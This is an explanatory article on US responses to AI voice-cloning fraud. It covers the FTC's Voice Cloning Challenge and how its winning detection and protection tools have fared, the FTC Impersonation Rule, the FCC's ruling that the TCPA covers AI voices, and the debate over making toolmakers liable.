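# The FTC Voice Cloning Challenge, the Impersonation Rule and US enforcement against AI fraud

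## The FTC's powers and the Voice Cloning Challenge

Voice cloning uses AI and recordings of a person to generate speech that sounds like them. It can let people who have lost their voice to illness or accident speak as themselves again. It also lets a criminal phone someone in the voice of that person's daughter or employer. Two US federal agencies deal with this kind of fraud. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers against unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates the telephone networks. Between late 2023 and late 2024, the FTC ran the Voice Cloning Challenge, a prize contest for defences against cloned voices. It also put into force a rule against impersonating governments and businesses, proposed widening that rule, and announced a group of cases about deceptive AI. The FCC ruled that the existing law on robocalls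 covers AI-generated voices. The contest was the only one of these measures aimed at finding a technical fix.

### From a voice sample to a fraudulent call

A cloning system first learns from many speakers how voices differ. Given a short recording of someone new, it computes a numerical description of that voice and can then read any text aloud in it. A related technique, voice conversion, takes one person's speech and renders the same words in another person's voice. Both need little audio, and a short clip from social media is long enough. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao et al., 2026) tested 18 open-source cloning models and found that the likeness improves fastest as the sample grows from a few seconds to roughly 8 to 12 seconds, after which extra audio adds little.

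In a consumer alert, the FTC (2023) described two scams that use cloned voices. In the family-emergency scam, the caller sounds like a relative in distress who needs money at once. In the other, a caller who sounds like a chief executive tells an employee to transfer a large sum or pay a fake invoice. Both have happened. *Proving human authenticity of recorded voices* (Triolo, 2024) recounts how a mother near Phoenix took a call from a man who claimed to have kidnapped her daughter. She heard the girl's cloned voice on the line while the girl was safe. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a company that lost $25 million after scammers impersonated its chief financial officer on a call. Listeners often miss such fakes. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) cites research in which listeners recognised current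 synthetic speech as fake about 69% of the time.

### What the FTC can do about deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Calling someone and posing as their grandson to get money is clearly deceptive, so the FTC needed no new law to call the practice illegal, but recovering the money was harder.

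For decades the FTC had relied on section 13(b) of the Act, which lets it ask a federal court for an injunction. Lower courts had read that power to include orders to repay consumers. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), in which a trial court had ordered a payday lender to pay about $1.27 billion. The Court held that section 13(b) lets the FTC seek injunctions to stop conduct, but not collect money for what a defendant has already done.

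That left section 19, which allows refunds and damages under certain conditions. If the defendant has broken only section 5, the FTC must first win an administrative order to stop the practice, then prove in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This process can take years. If the defendant has broken a trade regulation rule, which defines specific unfair or deceptive practices under section 18 of the Act, the FTC can sue for refunds immediately. Knowingly violating such a rule can also bring civil penalties, up to $51,744 per violation in 2024, whereas a first violation of section 5 alone carries none. A rule can therefore be useful even when it forbids something already illegal, and rules became much more useful after 2021. But making one is slow, because the FTC must find that the practice is prevalent, publish its plans in two stages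 and offer interested parties a hearing.

These remedies do little against a caller whom nobody can identify, or one who is abroad and has already spent the money. The FTC ran a contest, the Voice Cloning Challenge, to try to address that problem.

### The contest and its rules

The FTC announced the Voice Cloning Challenge on November 16, 2023. Its legal basis was section 105 of the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010, which allows federal agencies to offer prizes for solutions to public problems. The FTC had used the same law in 2012 for a contest on robocalls and in 2017 for one on the security of internet-connected devices.

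In a blog post the same day, the FTC argued that the private sector was rewarding AI development richly while technology to limit the harm lagged behind. It denied that the contest was "a techno-solutionist approach or a call for self-regulation". It added that if no viable ideas emerged, the contest would serve as an early warning to policymakers to consider stricter limits on voice cloning. Under the official rules, an entry needed only a score above zero on each criterion to be considered for a prize, although the agency could withhold the prizes altogether.

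Entries were open from January 2 to 12, 2024. Each had to work at one or more of three points: before the fraud, by keeping unauthorised users from cloning a voice or by authenticating real speech; during a call, by detecting a clone in real time; or afterwards, by checking whether a recording contains one. The judges scored entries out of 100:

- Feasibility, 50 points. How well does the idea work, how many consumers could it protect, and does it depend on changes to telephone networks or on the cooperation of phone makers?
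- Resilience, 30 points. How easily could criminals adapt to it, and how easily could its makers update it as cloning improves?
- Company responsibility and consumer burden, 20 points. Does the idea put the work on companies with the resources and information to do it, or on the person who answers the phone?

An internal FTC panel read one-page abstracts, watched the optional videos and could pass up to 20 finalists to three outside judges. The judges were Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton; Britt Paris, an information scholar at Rutgers; and Beau Woods, who heads the firm Stratigos Security. They also read an explanation of up to ten pages for each finalist. They judged the entries from descriptions and, as MPR News reported in *The government announced winners of a contest to tell real voices* (2024), did not test them under real-world conditions.

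The rules set a top prize of $25,000, a runner-up prize of $4,000 and up to three honourable mentions of $2,000 each. The judges instead chose four equal winners, whom the FTC announced on April 8, 2024. Three of them (OmniSpeech, Ning Zhang and OriginStory) each received about $11,700 of the $35,000 in prize money. The fourth, Pindrop Security, received recognition but no money, because organisations with ten or more people could not win cash.

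### Four entries, three kinds of defence

Two of the winning entries detect cloned voices. AI Detect, from OmniSpeech, a small company in College Park, Maryland, uses machine learning to distinguish real from synthetic speech by features such as inflection. OmniSpeech's chief executive, David Przygoda, told MPR News that synthetic voices are poor at moving between emotions, whereas a person can be amused in one sentence and distraught in the next. The company claimed in its contest video that the tool was more than 99.9% accurate, but Przygoda also said it was not yet ready for independent testing, which makes the figure hard to take seriously. Pindrop's entry, Voice Cloning Detection, splits an incoming call into two-second pieces and flags the suspicious ones. According to Biometric Update, it drew on technology Pindrop already supplied to commercial customers.

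DeFake, from Ning Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis, acts before any call takes place. The owner of a voice adds a distortion to a recording before posting it online. The distortion is too faint for listeners to hear but is computed to make a cloning system's description of the voice inaccurate. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026), which presents a newer method of this type, defines the goal as getting a speaker-verification system to reject any clone made from the distorted recording when it compares the clone with a genuine sample. DeFake is meant to make a recording unusable for cloning, so the FTC's description of it as "a form of watermarking" is loose. A watermark labels a recording so that someone can identify it later.

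OriginStory, from a team led by Visar Berisha of Arizona State University, certifies real speech rather than detecting fakes. Sensors in the recording device pick up signals from the speaker's throat and mouth while the microphone records the sound. If the two match, the system embeds a mark in the audio to show that a human produced it. According to Triolo, the system can distinguish humans from machines but not one human from another, a choice the team made for privacy. A certified call would therefore show the grandmother that a person was speaking, but she would still have to work out whether it was her grandson. The FTC said the sensors were "already integrated into many devices", but newer iPhones and Android phones did not have them.

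### What $35,000 could buy

On the day of the awards, the FTC's Office of Technology wrote in a blog post, *Approaches to Address AI-enabled Voice Cloning* (2024), that there was "still no silver bullet" for voice cloning. Fraudsters may be able to remove or alter watermarks. Studies disagree about how well detectors work, and detectors have to be updated as cloning improves. A bank whose system wrongly certifies a cloned voice as authentic could do more damage than a bank with no system. The office wanted telephone companies and AI companies to act before cloned voices reach their targets, and it thought AI companies could in some circumstances be liable for releasing tools without guardrails.

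The contest could not make companies adopt the ideas it rewarded. The judges could give an idea 20 points for placing the burden on companies, but nothing in the award obliged a phone maker to install OriginStory's sensors or a social network to run DeFake on its users' videos. The entrants kept their intellectual property, and the FTC received only a licence to use and display their submissions. The prize money would cover perhaps a month or two of one engineer's pay.

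A contest can draw attention to a neglected problem and lend small teams some credibility. The FTC's preferred precedent was its 2012 robocall contest. Call-blocking technology improved a great deal over the next decade, and some winners of the FTC's robocall contests built lasting businesses, though it is hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway.

### The winners since 2024

OmniSpeech released AI Detect in the Zoom App Marketplace in early 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *OmniSpeech Launches Real-Time Voice Deepfake Detection*. A user clicks once during a meeting and sees green for a likely human, red for a deepfake or yellow for uncertain. The announcement included no accuracy figures. OmniSpeech still planned to extend the product to Zoom Phone, so it covered video meetings but not the ordinary phone calls that family-emergency scams depend on. Przygoda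 has since told Serious Insights that no detector is perfect and that short bursts of synthetic speech are harder to catch.

Pindrop is the only winner with a score on a large outside test. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* uses 4,524 English clips, half real and half AI-generated, and keeps the correct answers private. In the June 2026 edition, Pindrop was right on 95.05% of clips. It flagged 6.2% of the real voices as fake and missed 3.7% of the fakes. But cloned calls are rare. If one call in a thousand used a cloned voice, a detector with these error rates would almost certainly catch it but would also raise about 62 false alarms, so more than 98% of its warnings would be about real people. A bank that can call the customer back may tolerate this, but a family would soon turn the detector off. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more clones.

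OriginStory remains a prototype. In an interview for Arizona State University's *Grounding media in the human body in the age of AI*, Berisha said it performed strongly in controlled settings, with algorithms built on data from about 100 people, and that the team was working to make the device smaller and run it in real time. The original pitch was to use sensors people already own, but the design now includes a radar sensor beside the microphone. RedTech describes the radar as additional hardware that could go into headsets, laptops and eventually phones.

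The useful evidence on DeFake concerns its method in general, and it is mixed. Sang and Liu, who propose audible background noise as an alternative, argue in *SceneGuard* (2025) that inaudible distortions are fragile because they sit in the faint or high-frequency parts of the sound, which MP3 compression and noise reduction tend to remove. Jin and colleagues had more encouraging results: the best distortions they tested degraded the output of most cloning models, and a standard noise-removal program seldom restored it. But a determined attacker can do better than an off-the-shelf program. Fan and colleagues, whose paper's title alludes to AntiFake, an earlier tool from Zhang's laboratory, concluded that such protections may give users "a false sense of security". The distortions probably deter careless scammers, but they can't protect recordings that people posted before they had heard of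 the problem.

### Detection in 2026

Berisha predicted in April 2024 that AI-based detectors would get steadily worse and at some point "stop working altogether". Early evidence supported his prediction. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that audio detectors' standard score for telling real from fake fell by about half on a collection of real-world deepfakes from 2024, compared with older tests. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on that collection.

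Commercial detectors have since done better than he expected. In May 2026, two of the eight systems on the Podonos leaderboard were at least 95% accurate. By the end of October, 13 of 28 were, with Pindrop in thirteenth place and OmniSpeech not listed. These later figures come from Selvarajan and colleagues, who work for the top-ranked company, Neural Defend, but the ranking is Podonos' own. The top system wrongly flagged only 0.1% of real voices as cloned, which in the example above would mean about one false alarm for each clone caught. Nine of the 11 free, downloadable detectors scored only between 48% and 63%, on a test where random guessing would score 50%.

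The best scores may not apply to scam calls, for two reasons. First, detection depends heavily on the cloning tool. Jin and colleagues ran nine detectors from the research literature on speech from each of their 18 models and measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags real speech. The median was 0.67% for OZSpeech but 41.33%, close to guessing, for Qwen3-TTS, which a scammer is free to choose. Second, phone networks narrow the frequency range of speech and compress it heavily. Podonos has released versions of its clips that imitate these effects, but as of the October release it had published no results for them.

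### The report to the FCC

In November 2023, the FCC opened an inquiry into AI and the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, and asked what other agencies were doing. In response, the FTC's *Comment of the Federal Trade Commission* (2024), dated July 29, mainly described the challenge's rules, judges and four winners. It also listed the agency's enforcement cases and rules, including the new one on impersonation. The FTC hoped that the winning entries would come to market, as some earlier winners had, and repeated that there was "no single solution to this problem".

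The commissioners voted 5–0 to file the comment, but one qualified her support. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) praised the contest as "the Commission's work at its best", since Congress had specifically authorised such contests. She added that her vote did not mean she supported every enforcement action and rule the comment mentioned, and that she would object where she thought the FTC had overstepped its authority.

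## The Impersonation Rule and the FCC ruling on AI voices in robocalls

The FCC and the FTC both acted while the judges were still choosing the contest's winners. On February 8, 2024, the FCC released a ruling that the TCPA covers AI-generated voices. A week later, the FTC announced its final Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses (the Impersonation Rule). Whether a call breaks the FTC's rule depends on whom the caller pretends to be, while the TCPA considers whether a real person is speaking and whether the recipient agreed to the call, so a call in a cloned voice can break both laws, just one, or neither.

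### From the first notice to April 2024

The FTC began work on the rule eight months after *AMG Capital* ended its usual way of obtaining refunds. According to its account in the Federal Register (2024), the process took more than two years even though almost nobody objected. An advance notice on December 23, 2021 drew 164 comments, none of which opposed going ahead. The FTC published a draft on October 17, 2022 and received 78 more. Two commenters asked for a hearing, so the FTC held one by video on May 4, 2023. Fourteen parties spoke, and there was no cross-examination because nobody disputed the facts. Only one commenter, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, urged the agency to drop the project. The final rule appeared on March 1, 2024 and took effect on April 1.

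### What the rule forbids

The rule contains two parallel prohibitions, one on impersonating governments and one on impersonating businesses. It is an unfair or deceptive practice to "materially and falsely pose as" a government entity, a business or an officer of either, directly or by implication, or to materially misrepresent an affiliation with any of them, such as an endorsement or sponsorship. The conduct must be in or affecting commerce.

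The definitions in the FTC's *Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* do much of the work:

- "Government" includes federal, state, local and tribal governments and their agencies.
- "Business" means any entity that provides goods or services, including a nonprofit. The FTC generally cannot sue a genuine charity, but it can sue a scammer who poses as one.
- "Officer" includes ordinary employees and agents, so a caller who claims to be a bank clerk is covered.
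- "Materially" means in a way that is likely to influence which goods or services someone chooses, or how they act in relation to them.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation complained that the 2022 draft of the Impersonation Rule, read literally, would forbid dressing up as an FTC commissioner for a Halloween party. In response, the FTC added "materially" and "in or affecting commerce" and explained that the rule does not cover impersonation in connection with political or other non-commercial speech.

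The FTC also gave 12 illustrative examples. They include phoning someone while posing as a government or business, mailing letters with a copied seal or logo, faking a ".gov" email address, and buying search advertisements under another organisation's identity. A caller need not name a particular company, and claiming to be from "card member services" is enough. Another example is the web address "rnicrosoft.com", which has an r and an n in place of the m.

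None of the 12 examples mentions AI. When Somos, which manages telephone registries, asked the FTC to list faking phone numbers as a violation, the agency replied that it did not need to list particular methods. The same reasoning applies to cloned voices, so someone who falsely claims to be calling from Microsoft to sell a repair breaks the rule whether or not the voice is cloned.

### An old offence with new remedies

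Government and business impersonation "has always violated the FTC Act", as the FTC told businesses, but the rule gave the agency a faster way to get refunds and the power to seek civil penalties.

The maximum penalty is now $53,088 per violation, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). The figure normally rises with inflation each January, but it did not in 2026. The Federal Maritime Commission's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026), which covers that agency's own penalties, reports that the White House budget office cancelled the year's adjustments because a government shutdown had prevented the release of the October 2025 price data.

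The FTC can prove a violation without showing intent, but to collect a civil penalty it must show that the defendant actually knew the practice was deceptive and prohibited by the rule, or that the circumstances fairly implied such knowledge. This should not be difficult when the defendant phoned strangers and falsely claimed to be a tax inspector. Victims cannot sue under the rule, so they depend on the FTC to bring a case.

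On the day the rule took effect, the FTC (2024) reported that consumers had lost more than $1.1 billion to government and business impersonators in 2023, over three times the 2020 figure. Bank transfers made up about 40% of the losses and cryptocurrency 21%. Reports of phone scams were declining, while reports of text and email scams were rising. A rule that covers every channel therefore makes sense, even if it has no special provisions for voices.

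### Consent under the TCPA

The TCPA was more than 30 years old when the FCC applied it to cloned voices. It forbids calling a cellphone or a home line with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person called has given prior express consent. The law makes an exception for emergencies, and the FCC has exempted some categories of call. Under FCC rules, a telemarketer also needs consent in writing, every artificial or prerecorded message must begin by identifying who is responsible for it, and a sales message must offer a way to opt out of future calls.

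Under the TCPA, people who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful. State attorneys general can also sue, and the FCC can impose fines. So the TCPA has many more potential enforcers than the Impersonation Rule.

Congress did not define "artificial" voice in the Act. The FCC held in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that cloned voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". It cited *Trim v. Reward Zone USA* (2023), in which a federal appeals court described an artificial voice as including a human-like sound that originates from AI. That case concerned text messages, so it offers only modest support, but the FCC's reading fits the ordinary meaning of "artificial". The FCC also held that a call in which an AI system plays recorded speech uses a "prerecorded"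 voice.

The TCPA's voice restrictions do not apply to a live agent who simply talks, and businesses might have argued that an AI system that holds a conversation is much the same. The FCC addressed this possible loophole by relying on its 2020 ruling about soundboards, which let an agent choose recorded phrases to play during a call. That ruling held that the Act still covered such calls even though an agent was present, and the FCC applied the same reasoning to AI. Twenty-six state attorneys general had asked for a ruling along these lines, and no commenter opposed it.

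Voice conversion, in which software changes a live speaker's voice, is a harder case. The listener hears an artificial sound, but a person is speaking, so the FCC's main reason does not clearly apply. The ruling mentions technology that makes it appear as though a real person is speaking on the call, which suggests that the FCC would treat converted voices as artificial too. But according to JD Supra, the ruling depends on whether a real person is speaking in real time. A defendant could use that interpretation to argue that a live, converted voice falls outside the Act.

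### Why "illegal" overstates the ruling

The FCC announced its decision under the headline "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", which was misleading in two ways. The FCC said in the ruling that it was confirming what the TCPA already covered, so it did not create a new prohibition. The Act also allows artificial-voice calls to people who have agreed to receive them, such as a pharmacy's call to tell a customer that a prescription is ready. The FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, included the exception for consent in her own statement, but the headline omitted it.

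Another limit concerns political calls. Swenson (2026) notes in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* that unsolicited automated calls to landlines are already allowed. A campaign that needs consent to send an AI-voiced message to a voter's cellphone may therefore not need it to send the same message to a landline.

Requiring consent is also an odd defence against fraud, because a criminal will not ask for it. The FCC argued that the requirement gives people either the right not to receive AI calls or the knowledge that they should be cautious about them. But a grandmother who believes she is talking to her grandson does not know she is hearing an artificial voice. The ruling is more useful after a fraudulent call, because a state or a victim who can find the caller can sue without proving deception.

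### The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire

The best-known AI robocall in the United States went out in January 2024, shortly before the ruling. Thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's suggested that they skip the state's presidential primary and "save" their votes for the general election. Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, said he had meant them as a warning about the dangers of AI.

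Before issuing the AI ruling, the FCC sent a cease-and-desist letter to a company that had originated the calls, according to Cooley's *FCC* (2024). In September 2024 it fined Kramer $6 million under the federal ban on misleading caller ID, because the calls had displayed another person's phone number. The fine therefore did not depend on the new ruling. Lingo Telecom, which had put the calls onto the telephone network, agreed to pay $1 million to settle the FCC's case over its failure to authenticate them properly.

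New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025. Swenson reports that he still faced fines and civil damages under federal law. The acquittal did not undo them, since a regulator does not have to prove its case to a jury beyond reasonable doubt.

The FCC's power to punish robocalls depends little on whether they use AI, as an earlier case shows. In 2020, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent robocalls to tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could expose them to arrest and debt collection. The calls did not clone a president's voice, but the FCC still fined the two men about $5.1 million under the TCPA for using a prerecorded message without consent. The 2024 ruling makes it harder for callers who generate speech instead of recording it to argue that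 the TCPA doesn't apply to them.

### Whether courts must follow the FCC

Trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the TCPA. The Hobbs Act, a federal statute, gives appeals courts exclusive jurisdiction over challenges to FCC orders. Trial courts had taken this to mean that they must apply the agency's reading, however far it strayed from the text (Steptoe, 2025). In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, decided on June 20, 2025, the Supreme Court held by 6 votes to 3 that the FCC's interpretation does not bind them. A trial judge must now find the "best reading" of the TCPA and give the agency's view only "appropriate respect" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2025). The decision applies to government enforcement actions as well as private suits (Cooley, 2025).

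*McLaughlin* left the AI ruling in place but gave defendants a chance to contest it. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2025) expects them to question whether a voice generated from a real person's speech is "artificial". TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025), by contrast, argues that the statute's own words cover AI voices, so businesses still need consent. Lawyers at the NCLC, a consumer law centre, add that Congress expressly told the FCC to write rules for artificial-voice calls, which should give those rules more weight.

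TCPAWorld has the better argument about fully synthetic voices, since computer-generated speech still seems artificial even when it sounds like a real person. The FCC's reading looks weaker for live voice conversion, where a judge could reasonably decide either way. Courts have already begun to disagree on other TCPA questions. Troutman (2025) reports that within weeks of the decision, two trial courts reached opposite conclusions about text messages on the same day.

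### The stalled disclosure proposal

In the summer of 2024, the FCC proposed rules for AI-generated calls that went beyond requiring consent. Its summary of the proposal lists a definition of these calls, transparency requirements for them, support for technologies that protect consumers, and protection for beneficial uses. Callers would have had to tell people when they were using AI. This would have filled a gap, because the existing rules require a caller to identify who is responsible for an artificial voice but not to say that the voice is artificial.

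The FCC does not appear to have adopted or withdrawn the proposal by December 2026. Under its current chairman, Brendan Carr, the agency has proposed other measures against robocalls. In October 2025 the FCC (2025) sought comment on using a call's foreign origin to improve blocking, and on removing outdated rules. An April 2026 proposal, described in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026), would make phone companies vet their customers more carefully. Such vetting might do more against fraud than a disclosure rule, since a scammer would ignore the duty to announce a fake voice.

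On August 31, 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, asked the FCC to exempt political callers from the consent requirement for artificial voices on cellphones. It argued that this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and improve polling. Swenson reports that callers would still have to offer an opt-out and make no more than three calls to each person in 30 days. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". The privacy group EPIC asked the FCC to reject the petition entirely. An FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026), and no decision seems to have followed.

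### Three calls under the two laws

Suppose a scammer uses AI to generate three calls in the cloned voices of real people and sends them to cellphones without the recipients' consent. In the first, the scammer poses as a bank's fraud officer and tells a customer to move her savings to a "safe" account. In the second, the scammer poses as a grandson who says he has crashed a car and needs bail money. In the third, the scammer poses as a sitting governor and tells voters to stay home on election day.

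| Element | Fraud officer | Grandson | Governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Impersonation Rule** | | | |
| Caller falsely poses as someone else | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| That someone is a government, a business or an officer of one | Yes, a bank employee | No | Yes, a state official |
| The lie is material to goods or services, and in or affecting commerce | Yes, it concerns a bank account | Irrelevant, as the rule already fails to apply | No, it concerns voting |
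| **Violation?** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** |
| **TCPA** | | | |
| Call uses an artificial or prerecorded voice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recipient has not consented | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No emergency or exemption applies | Yes | Yes, as the crash is invented | Yes, on a cellphone |
| **Violation?** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** |

A scammer who clones a bank fraud officer's voice to call a customer clearly violates both the Impersonation Rule and the TCPA. The customer may have agreed to automated calls from her bank, but not to calls from someone pretending to be the bank. If the scammer instead invented an employee and read the script aloud in their own voice, the call would still break the Impersonation Rule, but the TCPA would no longer apply because a live person would be speaking.

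The Impersonation Rule covers impersonating a governor, but not in this call, because telling people not to vote has no bearing on their choice of goods or services, and the FTC has put political impersonation outside the rule. The TCPA covers the call to a cellphone whatever its message, though it might not cover the same call to a landline. State election law may also apply, but the New Hampshire trial shows that a conviction is far from certain.

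The Impersonation Rule does not cover the voice-cloning scam most people picture, in which a caller imitates a grandson to get bail money from his grandmother, because the rule covers only impersonation of governments and businesses. If a second caller poses as a police officer or a lawyer to collect the money, that caller breaks the rule, but the imitation of the grandson still does not. The TCPA applies to the grandson's call only because it uses an artificial voice. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits the deception, but it gives the FTC only a slow way to recover the grandmother's money.

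## The proposals to cover individuals, toolmakers and platforms

When the FTC announced the Impersonation Rule on February 15, 2024, it also issued a supplemental proposal to add two sections. Section 461.4 would forbid impersonating individuals, which would cover a caller who clones a grandson's voice to get bail money. Section 461.5 would forbid supplying goods or services "with knowledge or reason to know" that someone will use them for unlawful impersonation, which could cover the company whose software cloned the voice. Almost all the debate was about Section 461.5. Neither section appears to be in force as of December 2026, and the FTC has meanwhile turned to the online platforms that carry scammers' advertisements.

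### Impersonating a person

Section 461.4 would cover anyone who falsely claims to be a particular person, real or invented, or to be affiliated with one. A romance scammer therefore could not avoid the rule by making up a name. EPIC (2024), in comments filed with five consumer groups, put reported losses to romance and friend-or-family scams at more than $536 million in 2023, up from $188 million in 2019. Section 5 already forbids these scams, but § 461.4 would extend the Impersonation Rule's stronger remedies to them.

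Some of the strongest opponents of § 461.5 supported § 461.4, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large investor in AI, and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA). The nonprofit Truth in Advertising listed other practices that § 461.4 could address in *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, including fake celebrity endorsements and companies' use of stolen personal photos to sell knock-off products.

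EPIC wanted the FTC to go further and ban people from falsely claiming to belong to a profession. In a recovery scam, for example, a caller posing as a lawyer offers to get back money that the victim lost to someone else. The caller can give their real name and still deceive the victim about being a lawyer. But such a ban would turn a rule about impersonation into one about false credentials, a much broader subject.

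### The first attempt to reach suppliers

Section 461.5 is based on the doctrine of means and instrumentalities, which is much older than AI. Under this doctrine, a company that gives others the means to deceive the public violates section 5 itself, even if it never communicates with consumers. In *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), the Supreme Court upheld an order against a manufacturer that labelled underwear "merino" although much of it contained little wool. The labels misled customers, although the shops that sold the underwear understood them.

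The FTC's 2022 draft of the Impersonation Rule would have made it unlawful to provide "the means and instrumentalities for" impersonation. The FTC gave the example of someone who makes and sells fake Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agent badges. But the draft did not specify what a supplier had to know, and commenters worried that it would catch innocent companies whose services scammers used. The FTC left the provision out of the final rule because it "warrants further analysis", Legal Dive reported.

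In § 461.5 the FTC added a knowledge requirement and presented the new version as narrower. The law firm Wiley pointed out in *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation-Fraud Rulemaking* (2024) that the words "goods or services" could also make it broader. Past cases had often concerned companies that produced deceptive materials, such as lists of false retail prices, but the new wording could reach makers of neutral tools. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI*, it could also reach a payment company that handles a scammer's money. Szóka and Jung, whose think tank TechFreedom opposed § 461.5, observed in *Comments of TechFreedom* (2024) that the proposal mentioned AI only once, in a footnote.

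Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, made clear that she had AI companies in mind. *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan, 2024) gives the example of a developer that makes a tool for generating deepfakes of IRS officials and knows, or should know, that scammers will use it to deceive people about their taxes. Khan argued that such developers are best placed to stop misuse, and that making them liable would "align responsibility with capability and control". The two other commissioners joined her statement.

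Khan's example, a tool designed to imitate IRS officials, is an easy case because such a tool has few honest uses. Most voice-cloning companies sell software that will read almost any text in almost any voice.

### Suppliers are easier to find

EPIC argued for pursuing suppliers on practical grounds. Scammers are often out of reach, and some of those who run romance scams in Southeast Asia are victims of human trafficking. A fine would hardly deter them. A supplier is more likely to have an address and a bank account, and may also be making money from the fraud.

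EPIC cited the FTC's 2019 complaint against Match Group as an example. The FTC alleged that the dating site Match.com used messages from accounts it had already flagged as fraudulent to persuade free users to subscribe, but blocked those accounts from messaging paying customers. Before the case ended, the *AMG Capital* ruling took away the FTC's usual way of recovering money. Under § 461.5, the agency could have sought civil penalties for this kind of conduct.

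The argument is weaker for voice cloning than for dating sites. If one company turns a scammer away, the scammer can download a free cloning model and run it at home. The people who published that model have no scammer's account to close and will probably never hear from the victims. Section 461.5 could still have hindered less skilled scammers by making fraud less convenient, but it couldn't have kept determined scammers from getting cloning tools.

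### Whether the proposal would have changed the law

The FTC said § 461.5 would not change what was legal, because section 5 already forbids supplying the means of deception. It also said the proposal would create no compliance costs. According to the FTC's hearing notice, *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, a16z disputed both points.

EPIC agreed with the FTC on the law, arguing that courts had long let the agency pursue companies that knew or should have known they were supplying fraudsters, as long as the harm to consumers was predictable. The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, read the cases more narrowly. It argued that a supplier is liable only if it passes on a false or misleading representation, and that the FTC had not identified "even a single incident" of this, let alone the prevalent practice that a trade regulation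 rule requires.

The FTC's claim that it was merely restating the law is convincing for fake IRS badges, since a fake badge is a false representation as soon as someone makes it. The claim is doubtful for general-purpose software such as a voice-cloning program, which is not in itself a false representation.

The claim about costs was worse. The Consumer Technology Association, the tech executives' network TechNet and SIIA all asked the FTC to examine whether § 461.5 would oblige companies to police the misuse of their products, what that would cost, and whether it would discourage useful technology. EPIC supported the provision because the threat of penalties would make companies investigate suspicious customers. Those investigations would cost money, so the FTC could hardly expect the rule to change companies' behaviour for free, though it could have argued that preventing fraud was worth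 the expense.

### What "reason to know" would mean for one company

A party has reason to know something if it should have inferred it from the facts available, even if it did not. Section 461.5 did not specify whose fraud a supplier had to have reason to know about. Any large voice-cloning company has reason to know that some customer will use its product for a scam. Read literally, the provision might have made the company liable on that basis alone. EPIC came close to welcoming this result, suggesting in a footnote that the FTC might presume that generative AI companies are on notice of fraud because their products are so risky.

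Szóka and Jung proposed borrowing a standard from the FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule, which applies to someone who "knows or consciously avoids knowing" about the wrongdoing. They stressed that the supplier's knowledge should concern a particular customer.

Suppose a company sells voice cloning by subscription. A customer uses it to pose as fraud officers at real banks, and three victims write to the company with dates, phone numbers and recordings. The company's liability for continuing to serve that customer depends on the legal standard and on what its staff do with the complaints.

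| Standard | Nobody reads the complaints | Staff read them and deliberately avoid checking the account | Staff confirm the fraud and keep the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to know (§ 461.5) | Probably liable | Liable | Liable |
| Knows or consciously avoids knowing | Probably not liable | Liable | Liable |
| Actual knowledge only | Not liable | Arguable | Liable |
| Supplier must itself pass on a falsehood (Abundance Institute) | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |

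Section 461.5 and TechFreedom's alternative differ mainly in their effect on careless companies, which would have good reason to read the complaints they receive under § 461.5 and less reason under the alternative. EPIC also wanted companies to be liable when their own data should have revealed the fraud, which might include someone using one account to generate the same script about a "safe" bank account in 40 different voices. EPIC rejected an actual-knowledge standard because companies need a reason to investigate before they are certain.

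The Abundance Institute's test is hard to defend because, at least under this doctrine, it would excuse a company that had confirmed the fraud and kept taking the customer's money. TechFreedom's wording looks like the best compromise because it would catch the worst suppliers without making every cloning company answer for crimes it had no specific warning of. However, a company could protect itself by handling complaints poorly.

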